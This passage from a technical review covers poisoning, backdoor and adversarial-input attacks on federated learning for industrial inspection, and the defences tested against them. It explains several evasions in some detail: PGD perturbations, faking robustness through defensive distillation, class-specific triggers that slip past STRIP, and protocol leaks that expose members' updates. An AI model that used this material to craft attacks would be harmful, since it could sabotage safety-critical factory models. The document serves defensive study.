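|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 40.3 | 10.0 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.0 | 24.3 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| FLTrust | 63.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 62.2 |
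| DnC | 65.0 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| ShieldFL | 64.5 | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| DP2Guard | 66.4 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

DP2Guard ranked first in every column, and its accuracy was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower than with 10% malicious members. On evenly distributed digits, its accuracy stayed at 95% or above under all four attacks.

However, its lead over the next-best rule is only 1.4 to 3.8 points, and some of the published figures look doubtful. For example, on evenly distributed clothing pictures, FLTrust has the same accuracy to one decimal place under the Fang and Min-Max attacks at all four malicious shares. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce identical results. This may be a copying error, but it makes small differences harder to trust.

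The tests of DP2Guard measured overall accuracy and included no backdoors. They support the claim that it limits attacks that make the whole model worse, but not that it would catch a member teaching a steel classifier to miss one marked defect. An attacker could also try the decoys that defeated Auror, since DP2Guard, like Auror, sorts members into two groups.

The method requires little extra computation. Each member sends two numbers per parameter instead of one and doesn't need to encrypt them. Han and colleagues report times per round close to those of plain FedAvg with 50 to 200 members, though they measured them on a workstation with four powerful graphics cards rather than on factory devices. Server 2 has to compare every pair of members, which means 1,225 pairs for 50 members and 19,900 for 200, but it compares ordinary numbers rather than encrypted ones.

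### Server 2 can recover every update

DP2Guard is so cheap because server 2 works with unencrypted differences, and this seems to defeat its privacy guarantee. Server 2 knows each difference $\hat g_i = g_i - \bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average update, and it sets the weights $\tau_i$, which add up to 1. At the end of the round, it also learns the combined update, because everyone does. It can therefore calculate

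$$\bar g = \sum_i \tau_i g_i - \sum_i \tau_i \hat g_i , \qquad g_i = \hat g_i + \bar g .$$

If the three plants have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the combined update is 4.75. The updates differ from their unweighted average by −1, +1 and 0, and the weighted sum of these differences is −0.25. Subtracting −0.25 from 4.75 gives an average of 5, so the updates are 4, 6 and 5. Server 2 followed the protocol and did not collude with anyone.

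The published privacy proof replaces server 1's messages with random numbers and assumes that server 2 could not detect the change. But server 2 could detect it, because it holds the matching shares and random numbers would not cancel the masks in them. Han and colleagues also tried gradient inversion and recovered only noise, presumably because they attacked the masked shares instead of the updates that server 2 can calculate.

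### The flaw in ShieldFL

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before DP2Guard, described a similar leak in ShieldFL, one of the schemes in the table above. ShieldFL uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Two servers, each holding part of the key, check a member's update by measuring the angle between it and the combined update from the previous round. Server 1 adds the same random noise to both updates, and server 2 decrypts the noisy versions.

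Suppose that the previous combined update was 5 and that server 1 uses noise of 300, 850 and 120 for the three plants. Server 2 sees 304 and 305 for plant A, 856 and 855 for B, and 125 twice for C. It subtracts the second number in each pair from the first and gets −1, +1 and 0. Every member has the previous combined update, so server 2 needs only one compromised member to find out that it was 5 and work out that the plants' updates were 4, 6 and 5. ShieldFL therefore failed to keep updates confidential from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn the data.

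Wu and colleagues considered using different noise for the two updates, but concluded that this would make the result wrong. That seems too pessimistic. For a single parameter with values $a$ and $b$ and noise $r$ and $s$,

$$(a+r)(b+s) = ab + as + br + rs .$$

Server 1 knows $r$ and $s$ and has $a$ and $b$ in encrypted form, so it can calculate the last three terms under encryption and subtract them.

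Wu and colleagues fix this by adding the noise later. Server 1 multiplies the encrypted updates, then adds noise to the products. Server 2 helps to decrypt the noisy products and returns their sum, and server 1 subtracts the noise. Server 1 therefore obtains only the final similarity, and server 2 receives only noisy products. The method requires encryption that supports multiplication as well as addition, but it needs two exchanges between the servers instead of four, and they calculate that it also uses fewer resources.

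The repaired scheme still needs two servers that do not collude and a trusted party to hand out the keys. A malicious server could also falsify the result. Wu and colleagues also list PEFL and LSFL, two-server schemes in which researchers had already found leaks. Poison detection depends on differences between updates, so a server that carries it out can easily learn too much.

Finding two independent servers is also difficult. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies struggled to set this up even when an outside non-profit could run one of the servers.

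### Proving that a hidden update is short

RoFL needs only one server and hides the updates from it. Each member uses a zero-knowledge proof, like those in the water-plant study, to show that its update's norm does not exceed an agreed limit.

For each parameter $w$, the member sends a commitment $g^{w} h^{r}$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a mask. The commitment hides $w$ but prevents the member from changing it later. If the coordinator multiplies all the members' commitments, it gets

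$$\prod_i g^{w_i} h^{r_i} = g^{\sum_i w_i}\, h^{\sum_i r_i},$$

from which it can recover the sum of the updates once it knows the sum of the masks. It rejects any member whose proof fails.

The limit has to follow the length of honest updates, which shrink as training goes on. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median of the lengths that members report. With updates of 4, 6 and 5, the limit is 7.5, so plant B can no longer send 600. But it can report a length of 6 and then send −7.5, which reduces the sum from 15 to 1.5. (With one parameter, the reported length gives away the update. With thousands, it reveals very little.)

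Lycklama and colleagues tested such limits against targeted poisoning, using digits and colour photographs. Without a limit, a single member could plant an error in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. A suitable limit stopped this. It also kept the success rate below 10% when a malicious member took part in every round and tried to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones or label green cars as birds.

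The limit did not stop attacks on rare inputs. When the same kind of attacker targeted European-style sevens, which few honest members had, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. For aeroplanes of one airline, reaching that rate took 500 rounds. Adding an artificial trigger to ordinary pictures had a similar effect because it made them rare. The attacker who used chalked steel sheets in the earlier example would also pass, because that update was only slightly longer than the honest ones.

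Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely, because a server that draws a few members from hundreds of thousands will rarely draw the same one twice. That assumption is reasonable for pumps at customers' sites, but ten steelworks would all take part in every round. Size proofs therefore protect steelworks against crude model poisoning but not against a backdoor built up over many rounds.

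The proofs also take time. The table gives the seconds per round with 48 members and a limit on each parameter. To save time, the coordinator can check only a random selection of parameters, which it chooses after the members have committed to their updates.

| Parameters in the network | Secure aggregation only | All parameters checked | Random selection checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 2 | 122 | 20 |
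| 273,000 | 21 | 2,216 (estimated) | 131 |
| 818,000 | 881 | 5,386 (estimated) | 1,114 |

The largest network already took a long time to train, so the proofs added relatively little time. Accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. For a network with 262,000 parameters, each member had to send 51 megabytes per round instead of about one. A factory's connection can easily handle that amount.

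A malicious member can still disrupt RoFL by using inconsistent masks. The coordinator notices this, abandons the round and tries again with other members, but a federation of ten companies has few others to choose from. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that finishes despite such behaviour and needs three exchanges of messages per aggregation instead of RoFL's six. Malicious members can then influence the result only by choosing false values within the limit. However, the tested settings assume that at most 5% of members are malicious, and a single malicious company in a federation of ten makes up 10%.

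### Combining only part of each update

In *Secure Partial Aggregation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed a scheme for industry in which members upload only a proportion of their updates, under cryptographic protection. With a suitable proportion, accuracy stayed above 90%, and in the best case a backdoor's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0%.

A backdoor usually depends on changes to many parameters, so leaving some of them out of the upload could plausibly break it. This defence would work less well if members could choose what to upload, because an attacker would choose the parameters that matter most for the backdoor. Uploading fewer parameters also doesn't limit the size of their values, so a member that wants to ruin the model could still send enormous ones unless the scheme also included a size proof.

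### What a blockchain can record

A blockchain is a list of records that many computers keep jointly. Each new block of records contains a code calculated from the previous block, so nobody can alter an old entry without the others noticing. In a federation, the list could show which member submitted which update and when. Members would only have to publish a signed commitment to each update, not the update itself.

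Such a record is useful after something has gone wrong. If the shared model starts to miss cracks in round 80, the companies can agree to open their commitments and examine the updates from earlier rounds. No plant can deny what it sent or replace it with a more innocent-looking update, and the coordinator cannot secretly change the history.

But the record does not show that the data were genuine. The entry for plant B proves that B submitted a particular number, such as 6, but not that B's cameras took the pictures, that its inspectors labelled them correctly, or that B trained on them at all. A poisoned update therefore still produces a valid entry, which the blockchain preserves.

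DP2Guard's blockchain records even less. It holds the combined results, the shared model and the weight given to each member, but not the individual updates. An investigator could therefore see that server 2 gave a member a low weight in round 80, but not what that member had sent. Han and colleagues assume that more than two thirds of the computers keeping the record are trustworthy.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the computers have to agree on each new entry, which delays training, and that all of them can see everything in the record. If members published their updates unencrypted, they would reveal what secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

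A public record can be a stronger check on the coordinator. In the scheme by Lesaignoux and colleagues, members publish commitments to their updates, and the coordinator publishes proofs that it excluded outliers by the agreed rule and averaged the rest correctly. Anyone can verify these proofs without seeing the updates. In tests, producing and checking the proofs took minutes. The coordinator still sees every update, so the scheme does not protect members' privacy from it.

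The proofs also hide which members the coordinator excluded, and how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that attackers therefore can't use this information to move their updates closer to the threshold. DP2Guard publishes every member's weight in every round, so an attacker can vary its update slightly each time and see how much its weight falls.

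## Filters and hardened models trained jointly by industrial devices

Even if every member trains a model honestly, an attacker can cause dangerous errors by altering the pictures or readings that the model later receives. Some defences therefore act on these inputs, or on how the model responds to them, instead of on the updates.

### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although a person would see little or no difference. Suppose a model inspects steel by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels (between 0 and 1) by a weight and adding the results. A score above zero means "crack". Every weight is $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and a picture of a cracked sheet scores $+1$. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights by 0.02 and brightens the others by 0.02. Each change lowers the score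 by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to $-1$, so the model passes the sheet. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary grey-scale picture. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.02.

In a neural network, the attacker finds the right direction for each pixel by calculating the gradient of the error with respect to the picture. The usual method, projected gradient descent or PGD, repeats the step

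$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + a \,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $f_w$ is the model, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the error. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $a$ in the direction that raises the error. The operation $\Pi$ pulls the picture back if it has moved further from the original than the attacker's budget allows. The calculation requires the parameters $w$, which every member of a federation receives.

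In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had 40 members attack each other's copies of a shared model for small colour photographs. The model classified 93% of ordinary photographs correctly and almost none of the altered ones. However, the attackers were allowed large alterations. Spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 colour values, the allowed change is about 0.08 per value, which is more than twice the customary limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) if the values ran from 0 to 1.

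Like an adversarial example, a backdoor trigger changes the input, but it works only because the attacker planted it during training. The same mark then works on many inputs without any calculation. An adversarial example exploits weaknesses that remain after honest training, and the attacker usually computes a new one for each input. A member that joins only to obtain the parameters can send only honest updates, so checking updates or training data would not reveal the attack. The two attacks are similar enough that *DeTrigger* (2024) can search for hidden triggers with the gradient methods that attackers use to compute adversarial examples.

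### FDA3 and the min-max objective

Song, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *FDA3*, proposed that industrial devices facing different attacks should train one hardened model together. They used adversarial training, in which the model practises on altered inputs with the correct labels. The general objective is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

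The inner part finds the most harmful change $\delta$ within a budget $\varepsilon$, and the outer part searches for the parameters that keep the error low under that change. In the steel example, the worst change lowers the model's score by 2 points. A different model might use only 100 pixels along the crack, with weights of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and also give the sheet a score of $+1$. The same attack would lower its score by only 0.2, so adversarial training favours this second model.

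FDA3 gives ordinary and altered inputs equal weight in the loss, which it averages over all the devices. It also allows for attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, the overall length of the change, or the number of pixels changed.

1. The cloud server keeps a library of known attacks, in the form of source code or programs. It assigns some to each device according to the device's type or location, and the device downloads them.
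2. While operating normally, the device saves inputs that its model classifies with high confidence and takes the model's own answers as the labels.
3. The device runs its assigned attacks on these inputs to make altered copies.
4. Ordinary federated training follows, with each device sending the server one gradient for every batch of originals and copies.

Step 2 saves labelling work, but it is risky if the model already has a backdoor. The model would confidently misclassify a picture containing the trigger, and the device would then train on the wrong label. Step 3 departs from the objective because the device makes the altered copies before retraining starts, and they stop being the worst possible ones as the parameters change.

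Song and colleagues simulated ten devices on one workstation, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They assigned each of five known attacks to two devices, and each device had 100 pictures. For comparison, they retrained other models on a single device's 100 pictures, using either one attack or all five.

The jointly trained model did best against all five attacks on both datasets. Against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a model misclassify it, it was 13.5 percentage points more accurate on digits than a model trained only against DeepFool. On unaltered digits, it was only 0.08 points less accurate than the original model.

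Under SIMBA, an attack that none of the devices had trained against, the joint model classified 73.8% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 71.9% for the single device that had trained on all five known attacks. With 50 devices instead of ten, the joint model's accuracy under SIMBA rose to 74.8% on digits and from 42.2% to 49.1% on photographs.

Hardening against known attacks therefore gave some protection from a new one. It is less clear how much of this protection came from sharing experience of different attacks. The ten devices together had 1,000 original pictures, while each comparison model had 100, so the extra pictures alone might explain the lead of 1.9 points. A model trained on all 1,000 pictures in one place would have been a fairer comparison.

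### An attacker who has the latest model

Song and colleagues assumed that an attacker could obtain the original model but could not crack a new version before the next update replaced it, so they aimed all their altered pictures at the original model. This is a reasonable test of an attack by an outsider with an old copy, but a compromised device in the federation receives each new version as soon as the server sends it.

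Experiments by Kim and colleagues show how much this matters. Their outsider trained a separate model from a different random start and altered pictures to fool it, hoping they would also fool the federation's model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the colour photographs. "Hardened" means the members used adversarial training.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Attack by an outsider | Attack by a member |
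|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| FedAvg, hardened | 80 | 77 | 30 |
| Each member alone | 38 | 38 | 33 |
| Personalised, hardened | 66 | 62 | 48 |

Hardening stopped most of the outsider's attacks but fewer than half of the insider's. In a test on fake-news detection, every insider attack still fooled the hardened model. The last row shows Kim and colleagues' own defence, in which each member combines three shared models in proportions that suit its own data. The attacker's model then differs from the victim's, so some attacks that work on the first fail on the second. This defence is 14 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than hardened FedAvg.

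Testing has also become stricter since 2020. The current standard is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that most earlier evaluations had overstated robustness by more than 10 points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) also describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. FDA3's published tests do not include it.

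*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used AutoAttack to test fast forms of adversarial training, which a small device might be able to run. On the same type of photographs, accuracy was between 40% and 45% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255. One method's accuracy fell from 43% at this limit to 0% at 12/255. These models were not jointly trained, but the results suggest that a plant should test its model against attacks somewhat stronger than those it expects.

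### When the hardening is fake

Joint hardening also gives a malicious member a new target. In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) found that such a member could use defensive distillation to replace the hardened model with one that passed the usual test but was still vulnerable.

A classifier divides its raw scores by a setting called the temperature, $T$, then exponentiates them to get probabilities. Suppose the attacker trains at $T=100$ and the correct class ends up 500 points ahead of the only other class. Dividing by 100 leaves a gap of 5, which gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%. The coordinator uses the model at the normal temperature of 1, where the gap is still 500. The other class then has a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which the computer rounds to zero. The error and its gradient also become zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the model looks robust.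 Anyone who divides the scores by 100 recovers the gradient and can attack as usual.

In the test, 51 members jointly hardened a model for handwritten digits, and the coordinator used Krum to filter their updates. With 24 malicious members, the model appeared to classify 82.0% of the PGD-altered digits correctly, about the same as without an attack. Rescaling the model's scores showed that its true accuracy on altered digits was 0.3%. To get past Krum, the attackers changed only the layer with the fewest parameters. However, accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97.4% to 88.4%, which might have made a careful coordinator suspicious.

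The trimmed mean averaged out the fake, but the "A Little Is Enough" attack still damaged the model. Under that attack, the model classified at best 46.2% of altered digits correctly, down from 92.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 99.0% to 94.0%. Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean, kept 79.0% accuracy on altered digits, but it faced only 12 malicious members, the most it can tolerate among 51.

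Adversarial training is fragile even without attackers. When Zizzo and colleagues used FEMNIST's uneven handwriting data, training failed to converge if half of the examples were altered from the start. It converged when they began with 10% and increased the share to 80% after 200 rounds. The resulting model classified 33.7% of altered characters and 72.3% of ordinary ones correctly, compared with 82.6% of ordinary ones without hardening. Longer attacks with more random starts lowered the robustness of the models trained on this dataset by another 10 to 20 percentage points.

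*Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), written a year later by most of the same researchers, proposes a better test. The coordinator calculates how far the model's outputs could move under any change within a given limit, rather than relying on particular attacks. For the simple steel model, changing each pixel by up to 0.005 can move the score by at most 0.5, so the cracked sheet keeps a score between 0.5 and 1.5. No attack within that limit can make the sheet pass, so the picture counts as certified.

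The simulated federation had 500 members, 35% of them malicious, and five took part in each round. The coordinator used the median, which fails when at least three of the five are malicious. This happens by chance in nearly a quarter of rounds, so the attackers only had to wait for one. On digits, the attackers' distilled model scored 95.2% under standard PGD, compared with 92.0% for the honestly hardened model. Certification exposed the distilled model, because at a limit of 0.1 the coordinator could certify none of its digits, compared with 91.4% for the honest model.

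The coordinator must choose the limit carefully. At 0.25, the level the honest model had trained for, certification failed for every digit because the calculated bounds grow looser with each layer. The coordinator can still compare how badly the two models fail. It also needs its own trustworthy pictures, and these tests used 1,000 digits or 100 photographs.

Zizzo and colleagues considered an adaptive attacker who knows exactly which pictures the coordinator will certify and tunes a distilled model to pass certification only on those. This attack did not produce a working model on photographs, and they report that the defence can preserve robustness even against this attacker. A coordinator could make the attack harder still by keeping its pictures secret.

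### Cleaning a model with a backdoor

A plant may also get a bad model from outside, for instance by downloading it or paying a service to train it. *A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDefend, which is designed for this case. A microservice is a small program that performs one job for other programs. "Collaborative" here means that a device and a nearby server divide the work, not that several parties train a model jointly. The attacker has full control of the original training.

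The device looks for triggers with a method called STRIP. It takes an incoming picture, blends it with each of $N=100$ clean pictures, and has the model classify all the blends. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives class $j$ for blend $i$, the average entropy

$$H = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( -\sum_j p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij} \Big)$$

measures the model's uncertainty. Blending a picture of a scratch with one of a dent should confuse an honest model. If it gives each class 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. A strong trigger still shows through the blend, and the model may give the attacker's class 99%, which with one other class makes 0.08 bits. A picture whose entropy is below a set threshold is suspect.

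The server then cleans the model in two steps.

1. It trains a CycleGAN, a pair of generative adversarial networks, on clean and suspect pictures. One generator turns clean pictures into suspect-looking ones, and the other turns them back. Since the round trip has to restore the original picture, the first generator learns to add the trigger and leave the rest alone.
2. It adds the trigger to clean pictures in this way, keeps their correct labels, and retrains the model on them together with the clean originals. The model learns to ignore the trigger.

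Liu and colleagues tested CoDefend on digits, traffic signs and two sets of small colour photographs. None of the data was industrial. STRIP wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.6% of clean pictures and missed at most 1.2% of those with a trigger. Checking 1,000 pictures took up to 90 seconds on a desktop computer, which is probably faster than most factory sensors produce data. Cleaning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to between 1.7% and 3.5% and reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. When a model had two triggers for the same class, the success rate after cleaning was below 5%.

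CoDefend had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, in a comparison with five earlier defences. However, its listed accuracy of 88.3% is from before cleaning. The correct figure is 87.2%, which ranks it fourth of six in accuracy instead of second.

Half of the pictures in the detection test carried a trigger, and the server had 500 suspect pictures to learn from. A saboteur in a steelworks might use the trigger only once. If one picture in 10,000 had a trigger and STRIP wrongly flagged 0.38% of the others, as it did on one set of photographs, it would flag 38 clean pictures and perhaps the one with the trigger. The CycleGAN could hardly learn the trigger from those. The device could still hold back the suspect picture for an inspector, which may be the more useful part of the system.

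Liu and colleagues did not test CoDefend against an adaptive attacker, but they acknowledge that it is less effective against triggers that work only on one class. STRIP depends on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture. If a chalk mark makes the model pass cracked sheets but has no effect on other pictures, blending can weaken the crack and therefore the backdoor, so the entropy looks normal. An attacker targeting steel inspection would want this kind of trigger. The cleaning also relies on correctly labelled clean pictures, so anyone who can mislabel those can teach the repaired model a new error.

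### Filters handed out at random

*Mitigating the Backdoor Attack by Federated Filters for Industrial IoT Applications* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2021) puts a filter in front of each member's model. The filter learns to tell inputs that carry a backdoor trigger from ordinary ones. The server builds several different filters using explainable AI, a group of methods for showing which parts of an input led to a model's answer. It sends the filters to the members at random.

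A member repairs a suspect input instead of discarding it, using what Hou and colleagues call "blur-label-flipping". This presumably blurs the region that contains the trigger and replaces the label that the backdoor produced. Keeping the input could matter in a factory, where a suspect picture may still show a real crack. The filters recognised backdoor inputs with up to 99% accuracy, and after the repair the victim's model classified up to 88% of the suspect backdoor inputs correctly. Even at 88%, about one repaired picture in eight would get the wrong answer, so an inspector should probably check the repaired pictures too.

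The server distributes the filters at random to guard against adaptive attackers. A malicious member can try triggers against its own filter until one gets through. If the server has built ten filters and hands them out evenly, only about a tenth of the other members will have the same one. That helps only if a trigger that passes one filter usually fails at the others. In Kim and colleagues' work, an outsider who practised on a separate model fooled an unhardened one almost every time, so similar filters may miss the same triggers.

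Several malicious members could also pool their filters and look for a trigger that passes all of them. Kim and colleagues tested an equivalent attack, using adversarial examples against personalised models. Combining models helped attackers succeed more often when the models had no adversarial training, but adversarial training largely prevented this. The server might therefore benefit from training its filters against attempts to evade them.

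Members do not build the filters, so they cannot poison them as directly as they can poison a jointly hardened model. They could still influence what the server learns from, such as the shared model or examples of backdoor inputs. They could also vary the trigger, since a filter that has learned to recognise a chalk cross may miss a smear of oil. *MITDBA* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) points out that most defences assume all malicious members use the same trigger, and studies dynamic backdoors, which break that assumption.

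## How the attacks and defences fare under realistic conditions

Researchers usually test attacks under conditions that favour the attacker. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested the PoiCGAN attack with 40% of the members under the attacker's control. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests overstate the danger and make three criticisms of them.

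Tests often give the attacker control of 20% to 50% of the members, let it take part on a fixed schedule and sometimes let it see the honest updates before it creates a malicious one. In a large federation, the coordinator chooses members at random, so an attacker can't count on being chosen. The test conditions are also too simple, with evenly distributed data, equally fast machines, reliable connections and mostly simple pictures. Finally, backdoors are usually measured by their success rate after the last round, which can be misleading because a backdoor can work in that round and fail in the ones before it.

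They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, assuming the coordinator draws 10% of the members each round. That is correct only for a single malicious member. If five of 100 members are malicious and the coordinator draws ten, at least one of the five takes part in about 41.6% of rounds, and the chance for any given five consecutive rounds is $0.416^5$, or roughly 1.2%. Over 500 rounds, such a run would probably happen a few times.

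### A hundred members, ten drawn in each round

Chen and colleagues simulated a federation of 100 members and drew ten at random in each round. They used FedAvg without any defence. Between 1% and 10% of the members were malicious and could see each other's updates, but not those of honest members. Training lasted 500 rounds for text and tabular data and 2,000 for images.

The study compared "ideal" and "practical" settings. In the ideal settings, the data were spread evenly across members and all the machines were equally good, except that one handwriting dataset kept its natural division by writer. In the practical settings, the mix of classes differed between members, those with slow machines trained for fewer passes, and those with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates.

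Instead of the final success rate, they report the average over the last tenth of the rounds, along with its spread. If $a_t$ is the success rate after round $t$ and $R$ is the set of those last rounds, the two measures are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} a_t , \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} (a_t - \mu)^2} .$$

A backdoor that worked perfectly in every other round and failed in the rest would score 50% with a spread of 50 points. The old measure would give it 0% or 100%, depending on when training stopped. They also tracked accuracy on ordinary inputs in the same way, since an attack that ruins the model is easy to notice.

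Under the ideal settings, several backdoor attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the datasets. Under the practical settings, the results varied much more:

| Data | Results under practical settings |
|---|---|
| Hospital discharge records | The edge-case attack worked at every malicious share, while three others did much worse |
| Shopping records | One attack did well at one malicious share, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed there |
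| Small colour photographs | Several attacks still worked, though success could swing widely between rounds |
| Film reviews and news articles | Several attacks still worked, and the stronger ones cost little accuracy |

The edge-case attack targets inputs that are rare in every member's data, so honest members have few examples that would correct the error. RoFL's size limits failed to protect European-style sevens for the same reason. A rare crack would also appear in few members' examples, so this result should worry a steelworks most.

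The attack that wrecked the shopping model was the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits the trigger into pieces and has different malicious members plant different pieces. Random drawing makes this coordination difficult, because with five malicious members among 100, two or more land in the same round of ten only about 8% of the time. Model replacement also did badly on both kinds of records. Chen and colleagues rule out enlarged updates as too conspicuous. If they applied that rule to model replacement, its failure is unsurprising, because the attack relies on enlargement to survive the averaging.

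They attribute the weaker results partly to the coordinator picking members at random and to the small share of malicious members. However, by their definitions, the ideal and practical settings differ only in how uneven the data, machines and connections are. If the coordinator picked members at random in both, backdoors worked almost perfectly under even conditions with at most 10% of members malicious. Ten steelworks with similar cameras and reliable servers may be closer to the ideal settings than to the practical ones.

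The preprint omits its results for untargeted attacks because they are incomplete, and it doesn't specify the triggers or the share of each malicious member's data that carried them. None of its six datasets comes from a factory.

### What the software offers

A company that joins a federation will probably use existing software. Chen and colleagues list 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from universities, and record a defence against poisoning for only three: IBM's platform, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower. All 14 offer some way to protect privacy, such as encryption or differential privacy.

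That count slightly understates the defences available. Twelve of the platforms offer differential privacy. If a federation uses it to hide each member's entire contribution, the software clips every update to a maximum length, which also blocks crude model poisoning. A company can also write its own aggregation rule.

However, Krum and Bulyan, the defences named in the three exceptions, can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared rules on unevenly distributed photographs. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. A plant manager who saw accuracy fall by 40 points after switching to Krum would probably stop using it.

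Shejwalkar and colleagues described plain averaging as the only rule that working applications used at the time. Their examples were not similar to factory applications, and included Google's phone keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk models at the Chinese bank WeBank.

### The case for a cheap defence

*Back to the Drawing Board*, which had two Google employees among its four authors, studied untargeted poisoning and argued that an attacker could realistically corrupt the data of at most 0.1% of members, or the updates of at most 0.01%. These limits are a hundredth of the 1% to 10% that Chen and colleagues consider practical, so experts disagree widely about what is realistic.

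They argue that controlling a large share of the devices makes little financial sense for an attacker. A keyboard app may have a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them, as some published attacks assume, would take 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones, then keep the network hidden and maintain the malicious software. Anyone who managed that could earn more by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

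With so few malicious members, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even plain averaging produced a usable model. It is unclear how much accuracy the model lost, because the paper's figures conflict. In the introduction, model poisoning by 0.01% of members lowered accuracy on handwriting by 10 points, and data poisoning by 0.1% lowered it by 2. In the results section, the drop is about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning.

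Their measure also makes plain averaging look better than it is, because they recorded the highest accuracy that the shared model reached in any round. In their attack on plain averaging, a malicious member multiplies its update by a huge number, such as $10^{20}$, which destroys the model the first time the coordinator draws that member. If 0.01% of the 34,000 members in the handwriting test were malicious, there would be three or four of them. With 50 members drawn per round, there is roughly a 90% chance that at least one malicious member takes part within 500 rounds. The recorded accuracy may therefore be that of the model just before it was destroyed. A coordinator could restore that version only if it had kept a copy and noticed the damage.

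The results for simple defences are more convincing. When 1% of members were malicious and norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean was in use, the attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in most settings. Clipping did about as well as the other two, which are more elaborate, and it takes hardly more computation than averaging. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of members malicious, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

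Limiting the amount of data each member may use also worked well against data poisoning. The study assumed that a malicious phone might train on up to 100 times as much data as the average member, but a federation of ten plants could not tolerate a ratio close to that. If nine plants have 10,000 pictures each and the tenth claims a million, the weighted mean gives the tenth 92% of the influence. If the contract capped every plant at 20,000 pictures, the tenth would get 18%.

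### Clipping and backdoors

The favourable results for clipping come from tests of attacks on overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested targeted attacks and backdoors, in 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and data distribution. Every member took part in every round, as companies do.

The table shows some of their averages for handwritten digits, in per cent. DnC is the spectral-score filter that was also used in the tests of DP2Guard.

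| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning | Success of targeted attacks and backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.4 | 76.7 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 69.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 29.1 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 53.2 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 22.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 18.8 |

Clipping raised accuracy under model poisoning by more than 15 points but made almost no difference to targeted attacks and backdoors. A steelworks that adopted it because of the 2021 results would have some protection against sabotage of the whole model, but very little against an attacker who wants the model to miss one kind of crack. Krum made targeted attacks considerably less successful, but under model poisoning it was less accurate than the plain mean.

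FLTrust was best in both columns, presumably because the coordinator's trusted data provide an independent estimate of the right direction. On unevenly distributed digits, its average accuracy under model poisoning was still 88% to 91%, while FLAME's was 55% to 71%. No other defence came close to FLTrust with uneven data, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defences are robust in that case.

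The averages don't show how results differ between attacks, and they depend on each rule's settings. FoolsGold, for instance, failed to run on the photographs with the settings Zhang and colleagues used. A team that tuned one rule carefully for its own data could get better results than those in the table.

### An attacker who works alone

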